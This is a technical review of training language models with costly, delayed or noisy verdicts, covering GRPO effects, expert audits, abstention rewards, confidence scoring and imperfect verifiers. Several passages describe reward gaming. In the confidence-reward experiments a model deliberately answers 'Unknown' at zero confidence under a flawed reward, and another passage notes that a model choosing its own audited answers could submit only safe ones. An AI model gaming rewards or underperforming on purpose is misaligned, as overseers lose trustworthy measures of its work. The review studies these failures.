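Group-relative training (GRPO) makes things worse, because it rescales the scores within each group. Suppose a group has seven wrong attempts and one abstention. If experts check one answer in 100, they check none of the seven in 93% of such groups. In those groups, each attempt scores 1 and the abstention gets an advantage of −2.65. When experts catch one wrong answer, the abstention gets only about +0.36. Training therefore discourages abstention even on questions the model always gets wrong.

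Skipping the division by the standard deviation restores the intended threshold on average. But when experts catch one wrong answer in a group of eight, the update is 100 times as large as it would be with full checking. If the developer caps the size of updates to keep training stable, the cap also shrinks the penalty.

Reviewers' mistakes become more damaging too. If they reject 5% of the right answers they check, a right answer earns 0.90 on average, the same as with full checking. But the entire loss comes from one right answer in 2,000, and each time training pushes the model hard away from a correct solution. If the model is right 90% of the time and reviewers catch every wrong answer they check, about 31% of the penalties fall on right answers. Reviewers might also behave like Becker's juries and pass a doubtful proof if they knew that failing it would bring a 199-point penalty.

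### Leaving unchecked answers out

The developer can instead train only on the answers that experts have checked. The average reward is then q times what it would be if experts checked every answer. Multiplying by q doesn't change whether the average reward for answering is positive, so the penalty stays at t/(1 − t) however few answers the experts check.

The choice of which answers to check matters, however. If experts skipped the proofs that were hardest to read, the model would never lose points for writing unreadable ones. GRPO compares answers within a group, so experts should also check whole groups. If they instead check each answer with a probability of one in ten, only 19% of groups of eight will contain two or more checked answers.

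The drawback is that the model learns from only a share q of the answers. At an audit rate of one in ten, the developer generates ten answers for each useful one. Unless users are producing the answers anyway, it is simpler to generate fewer and check them all. At the earlier estimate of $1,230 per review, $1 million buys about 810 verdicts, fewer than DeepSeek-R1-Zero used in two of its 10,400 training steps.

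Many of those verdicts would be wasted on groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. According to *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026), such groups routinely make up most of a batch. Its method tries a few answers to each question and drops the question if they suggest that the whole group will get the same verdict.

Suppose a model always fails half the questions and gets each of the others right half the time. Checking full groups of eight answers takes about 16 verdicts for each group found to have mixed results. If the experts check three answers first, and check the other five only when those verdicts differ, it takes 13 verdicts. But waiting for the first three verdicts adds a delay.

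### When a verdict is worth buying

In active reinforcement learning, the system decides whether to see each reward, and seeing one lowers its total score. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a trial of two cheap treatments in which evaluating each patient costs £5,000. If the treatments look almost equally good after 200 patients, another evaluation may not be worth the money. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) counts every reward towards the total, seen or unseen, and subtracts c for each one seen.

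For example, suppose a system can use either of two methods on a series of similar problems. One method succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%, but the system doesn't know which is which. A right answer is worth 1 and a verdict costs 0.5. Without any verdicts, the system averages 0.5 per problem.

If the AI buys a verdict on its first answer, it should keep its method after a success and switch after a failure. It then uses the better method 80% of the time and averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on each later problem. That is 0.18 more per problem than it would average without the verdict, so the verdict is worth buying if at least three problems remain. If a verdict costs 5, at least 28 must remain.

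A second verdict has no value by itself. If it supports the first, the system carries on as before. If it contradicts the first, the methods look equally good and switching gains nothing, but a third verdict can break the tie. Requesting the second verdict, and the third only if there is a tie, costs 0.66 on average and is worthwhile if the series has at least 15 problems. Krueger and colleagues warn that a system that evaluates each verdict separately will stop requesting them too early.

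They also show that the best strategy in this kind of problem is to buy verdicts for a while and then stop for good. A system that skips a verdict learns nothing, and it has fewer problems left on which to use what it would learn from a later verdict.

Many standard exploration methods fail here because they never request a verdict. They plan as if a guess about the rewards were true, whether the guess is optimistic or drawn at random, so their plans give no value to further information about the rewards.

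Krueger and colleagues propose the mind-changing cost heuristic. The system estimates how many verdicts in a row it would take to change its choice, then multiplies that number by c, the cost of one verdict. It requests a verdict only if the total is below a set multiple of the reward it expects to lose by sticking with its current choice. In tests with 10,000 rounds and verdict costs of 2 and 50, the heuristic never quite beat the best alternative, but it performed more consistently across the two costs.

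Schulze and Evans instead had the system simulate possible futures before deciding. With two options that succeed 20% and 80% of the time, and 0.5 deducted from the reward for each verdict, their method came close to the best possible result when there were more than 15 rounds. On 25 small random problems, it scored 60.2 on average, compared with 55.7 for a simple rule that checks each action the first few times and 48.5 for the mind-changing heuristic. But on a ten-state problem repeated 50 times, it scored 32.9, compared with 42.9 for the simple rule and 39.3 for the heuristic. This problem had more possible futures, and the method still ran the same number of simulations.

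These problems are tiny compared with training a language model. The systems in these experiments also aim to maximize the true total reward, including rewards they never see, while training changes a language model only through recorded scores. The developer should therefore choose which answers experts check, because a model that made that choice could raise its score by submitting only its safest answers.

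### Reward models in place of experts

A reward model is a neural network trained to predict the verdict, so that an AI system can keep training without an expert checking every answer. Eberhard, Metni and colleagues (2022), in *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used one to design molecules whose properties each take seconds to minutes to calculate. They first trained the network on a small set of true values, then used it to score the system's attempts. They report that this makes training orders of magnitude faster.

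The system may move on to molecules unlike any in the original set, where the predictions can be badly wrong. Eberhard and colleagues therefore calculated true values for a few of the molecules the system had recently visited and retrained the network on them. They found this step crucial. They also say that the method is poorly suited to sparse or delayed rewards. A referee's verdict is both sparse and delayed, since it covers a whole proof and arrives weeks later.

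A common substitute for checking a language model's answers is the majority vote, which treats the model's most frequent answer as right. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that with training on these votes, accuracy improved at first and then collapsed, because the training reinforced the model's mistakes and made later votes less reliable. When they removed the questions on which the vote was wrong, training stayed stable.

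Wang and colleagues then asked which answer keys are most useful to obtain, and measured how much a true key would change the advantages. Suppose five of eight answers agree on a wrong result, two are right and one gives another wrong result. The vote gives the five wrong answers +0.77 each and the right ones −1.29, while the true key gives the right ones +1.73 and all the others −0.58. The size of the change is 5.3. If none of the eight answers is right, it is only 2.8, because the true key just cancels a bad update.

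Nobody can calculate this value before getting the answer key, so the researchers trained small networks to predict it from signals such as the length of the answers and how much they agree. The method trusts the majority vote on some questions, gets answer keys for others and drops the rest. With keys for 20% of the questions, it consistently beat majority voting and came much closer to the results of training with every key.

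Other experiments report larger savings. *TraPO* (2025) came close to the performance of full supervision with 10% of the labels, and *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) claims to have surpassed full supervision with the same share. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) trained a small classifier on a few labelled examples to judge the model's reasoning, and matched the accuracy of training on 10 to 15 times as much labelled data. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) found that including some true verdicts helped stabilise training on a model judge's scores.

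In most of these experiments, a label is an answer key, which can grade every attempt at its question. An expert's verdict on a research proof covers only that attempt, so the savings may not carry over to research proofs.

A developer can also combine a cheap judge with random expert audits, using a standard correction from survey sampling. Let m be the judge's score for an answer and v the expert's. An unchecked answer gets m, and a checked one gets

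m + (v − m)/q

The average reward is then correct no matter how often the judge is wrong. If the judge passes everything, this is the same as rewarding unchecked answers as if they were right. A better judge needs fewer corrections. The table shows how many answers and expert verdicts each method needs to measure the average reward with the same precision, relative to full checking, which is set at 1. It assumes an audit rate of one in ten, a system that is right half the time and a threshold of 0.5.

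| Score for unchecked answers | Answers | Expert verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Paid as if right | 19 | 1.9 |
| Left out | 10 | 1 |
| Judge that is right 90% of the time | 4.6 | 0.46 |
| Judge that is right 99% of the time | 1.4 | 0.14 |

Audits therefore save expert time only if something else predicts most of the verdicts. The individual corrections are still large. A wrong answer that the judge passes loses 19 points if an expert catches it.

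### Waiting for the verdict

Waiting for verdicts limits training even when experts are free. The table is based on unlimited simultaneous checks and leaves out the time needed to generate answers and update the model. The reference point is DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 training updates.

| Time per verdict | Updates in 30 days | Time for 10,400 updates | Time if verdicts may arrive 8 updates late |
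|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.6 million | 2.9 hours | 22 minutes |
| 1 hour | 720 | 14 months | 54 days |
| 6 weeks | fewer than 1 | about 1,200 years | about 150 years |

Hiring more referees lets more answers be checked before each model update, but it doesn't allow more updates. Verdicts on one version of the model, however many there are, can't show what the next version would get wrong.

The last column describes asynchronous training, in which the developer keeps updating the model while waiting for earlier answers. *DORA* (2026) defines staleness as the number of versions between the model that gave an answer and the model now in training, and sets an upper limit on it. If the model changes every hour and a verdict takes six weeks, the verdict is on an answer from a model 1,008 versions old.

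The usual correction weights each answer by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. This ratio can grow so large that a few answers outweigh all the others in an update. If each of an answer's 1,000 tokens becomes 0.5% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 147 times as probable. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) reports that when answers were ten updates old, a few of them came to dominate the updates, and then reward and accuracy dropped abruptly, even though the experimenters had capped the ratios.

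In *GAC* (2026), training was stable without delay but collapsed after about 220 steps with a staleness of 8, about 150 with 16 and about 130 with 32. Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may not help much. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) suggests that, under certain conditions, training collapses once the learning rates of all updates add up to roughly the same total, whatever the delay. Smaller updates would then postpone the collapse without letting the model learn more before it.

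Other designs tolerate short delays better. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), which samples one answer per question and so doesn't compare answers within a group, reports a run of 6,000 updates with a staleness of about 4. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes a system that rejects the stalest answers when too many are waiting. Rejecting answers makes sense when a program gives the verdicts, but with expert review it could discard a $1,230 report. The delays in these experiments are far shorter than 1,008 updates and come mainly from generating answers and waiting to train on them.

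Late verdicts can also train a model to answer or abstain at the wrong times. In the earlier example, where a model improves from 20% to 80% right, verdicts on its old answers would still push it towards abstaining, even though its new answers would score +0.6 on average with a penalty of 1.

A late verdict still has some uses. A correct proof remains correct, so the developer can train the current model to imitate it. The developer can also add the verdict to a reward model's training data and use the reward model's immediate scores while waiting for more verdicts. But if reviews take six weeks and the developer waits for each round before starting the next, the reward model gets new expert verdicts fewer than nine times a year. At one update an hour, the model being trained changes about 1,000 times between rounds, and it may start writing proofs unlike any the experts have judged.

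## Experiments: training models to abstain

A penalty for wrong answers works only if the model tries abstaining, learns when abstaining earns more reward than answering, and can judge how likely it is to be right. Researchers have tested this mainly on questions with answer keys, where checking an answer takes almost no effort.

### Rewards for "I don't know"

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Granite (2 billion parameters) and Qwen (4 billion), on four-option questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one lost 1, and the reward r for abstaining varied between training runs. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) on average, so it beats abstaining when p is above (1 + r)/2. The table shows this threshold and the percentages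 of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward r | Threshold | Granite: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 | 48.6 | 6.6 | 65.4 | 27.3 | 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 38% | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
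| 0.3 | 65% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

Both models abstained more often as the reward for it rose. At r = −0.5, the threshold equals the chance of guessing correctly among four options, so abstaining never has a higher expected reward than answering, and neither model abstained.

Granite's behaviour mostly reflects its average accuracy. It was right 47% of the time when it could not abstain, and a model whose decisions depended only on this average would always answer at thresholds below 47% and never answer at thresholds above it. Granite came close to doing that. At r = 0 it was right on 71% of the questions it still answered, which suggests some ability to pick its better answers, but it answered only about 21. At r = 0.3 it stopped answering altogether. That earned 0.30 points per question, while its behaviour at r = 0 would have earned 0.32 under the same reward, so it had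 little to gain by answering.

Qwen was more selective at r = 0.3, where it was right on 82% of the questions it answered, up from 71% before training. But at r = 0, its extra abstentions replaced right answers while the number of wrong answers barely changed, and its average score under that reward fell from 0.38 to 0.29. Jha and colleagues used only about 100 test questions, so a difference of ten percentage points could be chance. They conclude that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce errors on multiple-choice questions without a severe loss of accuracy. That is generous, since Qwen's share of right answers fell by 17 percentage points at r = 0.3 and Granite's fell to zero.

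The same method failed to teach abstention on Hendrycks MATH, a set of hard problems where the model has to write its own answer. Before training, Granite abstained on 0.03% of them, so only about one in 400 groups of eight answers would contain an abstention to learn from. After training with r = −0.25, it never abstained. Its share of wrong answers still fell from 54% to 34%, because it got better at math.

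Jha and colleagues tried to solve this exploration problem by first training Granite on examples of abstaining. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know" before starting reinforcement learning. On MATH with r = −0.5, Granite then got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. But random examples can't teach a model which questions to decline. On the medical questions with r = 0, Granite abstained 73% of the time after this preparation and got 48% of the questions it answered right, about the same as when it had to answer everything.

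In another version, Jha and colleagues used "I don't know" as the training answer only for questions that Granite had got wrong, which should have taught it to be selective. On MATH with r = −0.5, it was then right on just 39% of the problems it attempted. They suspect that this version contained too many examples of abstaining, because Granite already declined about 60% of questions before reinforcement learning began.

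### Training on a stated threshold

Terven and colleagues put the threshold t in the question and trained models on their scale, which gives 1 − t points for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Their earlier runs give the clearest comparison between training with and without a penalty. In those runs, they trained three models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, either on this scale or with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. They then used the scale with the penalty to score all the models on two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open.

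Training with the penalty raised the average score by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question across the six combinations of model and question set. The resulting scores still lay between −0.043 and +0.034, and only one was above zero, which is the score for never answering. The penalty therefore prevented a lot of harmful guessing, but at the thresholds tested it rarely made the models' answers better than no answers.

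The main experiment trained Qwen3-14B with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. The model had to reply without a search or extended reasoning. One version of the training varied the penalty with the stated threshold, while a control version stated the same thresholds but always scored answers as if the threshold were 0.75. Terven and colleagues also tested two filters that release or withhold the model's answers without changing the model.

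The simpler filter uses the probability that the original model assigns to "True" when asked whether its proposed answer is true. This probability is usually too high, so the researchers adjusted it using 500 questions with known answers. For the second filter, the learned selector, they trained a copy of the model on 8,000 of the original model's answers to predict whether an answer is correct. The table gives averages over the two test thresholds on 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The shares of right and wrong answers follow from the reported answer and error rates.

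| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45.3% | 34.1% | 20.6% | −0.141 |
| Trained, penalty follows the threshold | 21.5% | 6.1% | 72.4% | +0.009 |
| Trained, penalty fixed | 31.9% | 14.4% | 53.7% | −0.027 |
| Adjusted confidence filter | 15.6% | 4.6% | 79.8% | +0.024 |
| Learned selector | 26.4% | 4.5% | 69.1% | +0.042 |

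Reinforcement learning removed most of the wrong answers, but also about half of the right ones. The simple filter scored higher without training the model, though Terven and colleagues did not plan a statistical test of that difference. The selector did even better. It released far more right answers than the simple filter, with about the same number of wrong ones, and its advantage held in all three training runs. Adjusting the simple filter with the selector's 8,000 examples didn't help, so the selector's gain came from learning to judge answers better.

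The threshold in the question also had little effect on whether the trained models answered. The next table shows how often each method answered a fixed set of 200 TriviaQA questions.

| Method | t = 0.60 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 78.0% | 78.0% | 75.0% |
| Trained, penalty follows the threshold | 29.8% | 30.3% | 24.5% |
| Trained, penalty fixed | 46.3% | 47.5% | 43.0% |
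| Adjusted confidence filter | 46.5% | 23.5% | 0% |
| Learned selector | 45.7% | 33.5% | 1.3% |

Training made the model more cautious at every threshold, but the model hardly learned to distinguish a demand for 60% confidence from one for 95%. Varying the penalty with the threshold gave no clear benefit over the fixed penalty. The model trained with the varying penalty scored higher in two of the three pairs of runs and lower in the third. A filter follows the threshold automatically, because a program compares a confidence score with the threshold.

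These runs are weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general. Each used 504 questions and 252 updates, compared with the 10,400 updates that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Longer training might have taught the model to use the threshold.

None of the methods beat constant abstention on NQ-Open, which they had not seen in training or adjustment. The selector came closest, with an average score of −0.012, but 43% of the answers it released were marked wrong. Some of these may have been right, because the verifier accepted only answers that matched a listed alias after normalisation. A human reviewer, working from labels that ChatGPT proposed, checked a sample of 62 rejected answers from both question sets and found that 40 were correct. The sample was not representative, so it doesn't give the overall rate of false rejection. Correcting the labels of the reviewed answers raised the selector's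 score on NQ-Open to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether its answers were worth releasing.

### Telling a model when to answer

Developers could avoid training models to abstain if the models followed an instruction about how confident they must be before answering. The original Qwen3-14B barely followed such instructions, and the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' test scored below zero even when told that the penalty for wrong answers was high.

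In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found a stronger response in larger models. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to choose an option. The researchers then let it abstain and warned it that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. It got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined 56.6%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. Assuming its answers would have stayed the same, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined.

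In another test, they told each model to answer only if it was more than T% confident and otherwise to ask an all-knowing model for help. They varied T from 0 to 100 and stated no points or penalties, so this tested whether models follow a threshold and not whether they can work one out from the stakes. For each model they estimated the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain, given its confidence when it couldn't abstain. For GPT-4o the result was approximately

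T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

If a model followed the instruction exactly, its break-even threshold T, the stated threshold at which it is as likely to abstain as to answer, would equal its confidence. GPT-4o's break-even threshold is 46% when it is 80% confident, and only 82% when it is fully confident. On this estimate, when the stated threshold is 90%, GPT-4o abstains more often than not even on answers it is certain of.

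The multiplier was 1.49 for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B. Gemma gave its confidence too little weight, since ten extra points of confidence offset a rise of only 6.6 points in the threshold. DeepSeek's weighting was almost exactly right, although a model can weight its confidence correctly and still abstain too often or too rarely.

Gemma's behavior depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. With the original prompt, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. They also dropped a Llama model from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions when free to do so. Their results show that some models can act on a stated threshold, but not how reliably an ordinary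 user's instruction would work.

### Changing and reading a model's internal signals

Kumaran and colleagues also changed Gemma's confidence directly. They measured how its internal activity differed between questions it answered with high and low confidence, then added or subtracted this difference while it worked on new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that an internal signal of confidence helps cause abstention. But the signal poorly predicted which answers were right. Gemma answered nearly three times as many questions at the high-confidence extreme as at the low-confidence one, yet its accuracy on them was only 5.5 percentage points lower.

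Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, intervened in a similar way on questions that have no answer, or none in the text supplied. They identified the parts of ten models that make abstaining more likely and amplified the output of those parts, without stating a penalty or training on one. Moderate amplification cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models tried to answer from 29.6% to 19.7% on average, but it also raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%.

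Stronger amplification did not always help. In Qwen 3.5 4B, tripling the output cut the share of unanswerable questions the model tried to answer from 38.0% to 14.7%, but a hundredfold increase brought the share back to 38.0%. In two Gemma models, the share kept falling as amplification rose to a thousandfold.

Reading the signals worked better than amplifying them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network on the activity of these parts and used it to decide when to abstain. The share of correct decisions rose from 69.2% to 81.4%, and the share of answerable questions that the model declined fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Here, as with the selector that Terven and colleagues trained, the model contained more information about when to abstain than its own behaviour used, and a separate component could extract some of it. However, recognising that a question has no answer may be easier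 than recognising one's own mistake, so the size of the gain may not carry over to detecting mistakes.

### Rewards for honest confidence

If a model states its confidence instead of abstaining, the reward has to make both honesty and effort pay. Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards do this. Let f(s) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence s, and g(s) the reward for a wrong one. Three conditions are enough to ensure that neither misstating confidence nor answering wrongly on purpose raises the expected reward:

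1. s·f′(s) + (1 − s)·g′(s) = 0 for every s, so that a model gains nothing by moving slightly away from its true probability.
2. As s rises, f never falls and g never rises.
3. At almost zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The third condition is easy to break. If a right answer earns 1 − m(1 − s)² and a wrong one loses ms², a model that honestly reports its chance p of being right as its confidence s expects p − mp(1 − p) points. With m = 1 this is p², which is positive whenever p is above zero. With m = 2 it is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. In that case, a model with a 30% chance of being right expects to lose 0.12 points if it tries and reports its confidence honestly, but it loses almost nothing if it deliberately answers wrong and reports almost no confidence.

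To see whether models exploit this, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics problems with checkable final answers and on reading questions with some of the sources removed. The table shows the model's accuracy on questions of medium difficulty. DeepMath is the harder of the two mathematics sets.

| Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Do honesty and effort pay? | BigMath | DeepMath | Reading, sources removed |
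|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Effort only | 75.5% | 39.4% | 42.5% |
| 1 − (1 − s)² | −s² | Yes | 74.8% | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| s | s + ln(1 − s) | Yes | 74.6% | 22.6% | 40.0% |
| 1 − 2(1 − s)² | −2s² | No | 75.2% | 0.0% | 23.2% |
| 1 + ln(s) | ln(1 − s) | No | 69.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |

The two rewards that break the third condition destroyed accuracy on DeepMath and badly reduced it on the reading questions. Accuracy on the reading questions fell by the largest proportion on the hardest ones, as the theory predicts, because honest effort brings the least reward on those questions. In some cases the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same rewards did little harm on BigMath, and Tan and colleagues do not establish exactly when the problem appears.

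The reward in the third row, which counts every threshold equally, meets all of Tan and colleagues' conditions, yet accuracy on DeepMath fell by 17 points. The conditions concern what a perfect reward-maximiser would do, and a model in training may respond differently. The large penalty for confident errors may be one cause. A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 3.6 points under this reward, but less than 1 point under the reward in the second row, which barely reduced accuracy on any of the three sets. The second row's reward looks safer on this evidence.

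### The same training with expert verdicts

These five studies used mathematics problems and factual, medical and reading questions, and checked every answer against a stored key or label. None tested research proofs or professional work. Someone who works on a proof for hours may find a gap in it, and a model might likewise learn more about its chances of success by attempting a proof than by answering a trivia question at once. But long arguments also give a model more places to make a mistake it doesn't notice. A developer therefore can't tell from these results whether a model would judge its proofs better or worse than its short answers.

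Repeating Terven and colleagues' experiments with expert reviewers would be very expensive. The table shows the estimated cost for each method, which is the number of verdicts it used multiplied by the earlier estimate of $1,230 per review.

| Method | Verdicts | Cost with expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted confidence filter | 500 | $615,000 |
| Learned selector | 8,500 | $10.5 million |
| One run of reinforcement learning | up to 12,096 | up to $14.9 million |

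The figure for reinforcement learning is an upper limit because abstentions need no review. Each run produces new answers, so the twelve runs in the experiment would have needed up to 145,000 verdicts. The three selector runs shared one set of 8,000 answers from a model that didn't change, so experts could judge them all in a single round. If each of the 252 reinforcement learning updates had to wait six weeks for verdicts, they would take 29 years.

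The filter needs the fewest verdicts, but at strict thresholds it may release almost nothing. On TriviaQA with a threshold of 0.85, it released two answers out of 2,000, both correct. The selector released about 418, and 89% of them were correct.

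## Experiments: training with cheap and faulty verifiers

The abstention experiments relied on stored answer keys and labels. When a developer has no key, the affordable verifier is often a language model, which makes mistakes. Whether it is accurate enough for training depends on how often it is wrong and whether its mistakes keep favouring the same answers.

### Correcting for random errors

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a verifier's errors as random. The verifier accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, regardless of their content. A right answer receives an average reward of 1 − b, and a wrong one receives a. Right answers still receive more on average as long as a + b is below 1, but the gap shrinks from 1 to 1 − a − b.

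One of the two proposed corrections, the backward correction, replaces each reward r with (r − a)/(1 − a − b), where a is the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts and b is the share of right answers it rejects. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted answer (r = 1) scores 1.29 and a rejected one (r = 0) scores −0.14. Right answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. But when a + b is close to 1, the division inflates the scores and makes training unstable.

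The forward correction needs only b. It gives accepted answers a weight of b and rejected ones a weight of b − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in this example. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for right answers and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for wrong ones. Training makes wrong answers less probable, and right ones become more probable because the probabilities must add up to 1.

GRPO would cancel both corrections when it standardises the rewards, just as it cancels a penalty in groups without abstentions. Cai and colleagues therefore put the corrected values directly into the update. Their uncorrected runs still standardise the rewards, so part of any gain in the corrected runs may come from skipping that step.

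They trained small models on mathematics problems and flipped verdicts at these rates. Both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training on the true verdicts. In a harder test, the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of right answers in ordinary formats and 45% of those in unusual formats, such as decimals. After uncorrected training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 17.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, down from 20.3% before training. It averaged 31.2% with one correction and 31.9% with the other.

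Outside such tests, the developer has to estimate b. Cai and colleagues do this with an appeals step, in which a small model judge re-examines a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected. Suppose the checker accepts 600 of 1,000 answers, and the judge re-examines 40 of the 400 rejections and overturns ten. A quarter of the sample was overturned, so probably about 100 of the 400 rejections were false. If the 600 accepted answers are right, about 700 answers are correct in total, and b is about 100/700, or 14%.

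The table shows average accuracy on the six benchmarks after training with a real checker and judge.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Model judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
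| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Training with the model judge gave worse results than training with the rule-based checker in all four cases, and it left the Llama model less accurate than before training. Using appeals alone also gave worse results than the checker in three cases, perhaps because the judge accepted some wrong answers. Using the appeals to estimate b and correcting for it gave the best average in every case, but the gain over the plain checker was only 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points.

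### How much random error training can survive

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, did not correct the errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. Each time a problem came up, they reversed every test result for the whole group of answers with probability p.

Reversing all of a group's results reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average update is 1 − 2p times what it would be without errors. The update is still in the right direction if p is below one half, but the developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many verdicts to estimate it equally precisely. The table compares this estimate with the measured drop in the share of tests passed late in training. Without errors, that share was 89.0%.

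| Groups reversed | Average push | Verdicts needed | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times | 0.6 points |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times | under 1 point |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6 times | 2.0 points |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times | large |

These results need some caution because the study used only 90 test problems. At 20%, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The model could also still learn the format from a useless verifier, because answers without a proper code block lost a quarter of a point whether or not the results were reversed.

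Reversing all the verdicts in a group is also a mild kind of error. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of verdicts on individual answers instead, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% for whole groups and 90.0% without errors, though most of these comparisons rest on a few runs. One likely reason is that the two kinds of error have different effects when all eight answers in a group are wrong. If every verdict is reversed, the answers all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, but a single reversed verdict gives a wrong answer an advantage of +2.65. With errors in 10% of verdicts, 57% of such groups contain at least one. Real verifiers usually misjudge individual answers, so the tolerance for 20% error may not carry over to them.

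In these experiments the model could not earn anything by abstaining. The same error rate does more damage when wrong answers carry a penalty. Suppose the developer wants a threshold of 0.75 and the verifier misjudges 20% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The earlier formula then moves the threshold to 0.92, so a model that is 85% sure should answer but would learn to abstain. A verifier that is accurate enough to teach a model to solve problems may therefore be too inaccurate to teach it when to answer.

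### Errors that repeat

If the answer key is wrong for a question, the same error recurs every time that question comes up, so training keeps rewarding answers that match the key and making correct answers less likely.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested how much wrong answer keys harm training. Earlier experiments had reported that models learned nearly as well from keys that were all wrong as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the supposedly wrong keys with AI models and by hand, and found that at least 16% were right. After they removed these, 12,769 problems with wrong keys remained.

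Qwen2.5-Math 7B was 8.5% to 10% less accurate when trained on wrong answer keys than when trained on correct ones. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in the required box. The loss in accuracy grew from 1.5% when a tenth of the keys were wrong to 9.8% when all were.

When half the answer keys were wrong, none of the five modified training methods that Zhu and Kang tried reliably beat plain GRPO. One of the five was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which Zhu and Kang supplied with the true error rates.

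The two results are compatible, because the correction assumes that right answers pass more often than wrong ones. This was true even in Cai and colleagues' harder test, where right answers in the worst format passed 55% of the time and wrong ones 20%. On a question with a wrong answer key, right answers never pass, and rescaling the verdicts by an average error rate can't fix that.

The wrong answer keys in this experiment came from the model's own earlier mistakes, so the model could match them easily. It learned less than it did with correct keys, but its average reward during training was 149% higher, so a developer who watched only the reward would have preferred the worse run.

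Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human errors in reference answers. They took 600 questions from BIRD, a set of tasks that ask for a database query, and corrected 372 of the reference queries. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original queries gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. For repeated errors like these, correcting the reference answers helps more than changing the training method.

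### Expert judgment bought once

For open-ended work, experts can write a rubric instead of an answer key. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if the criterion describes something harmful. A model checks whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available.

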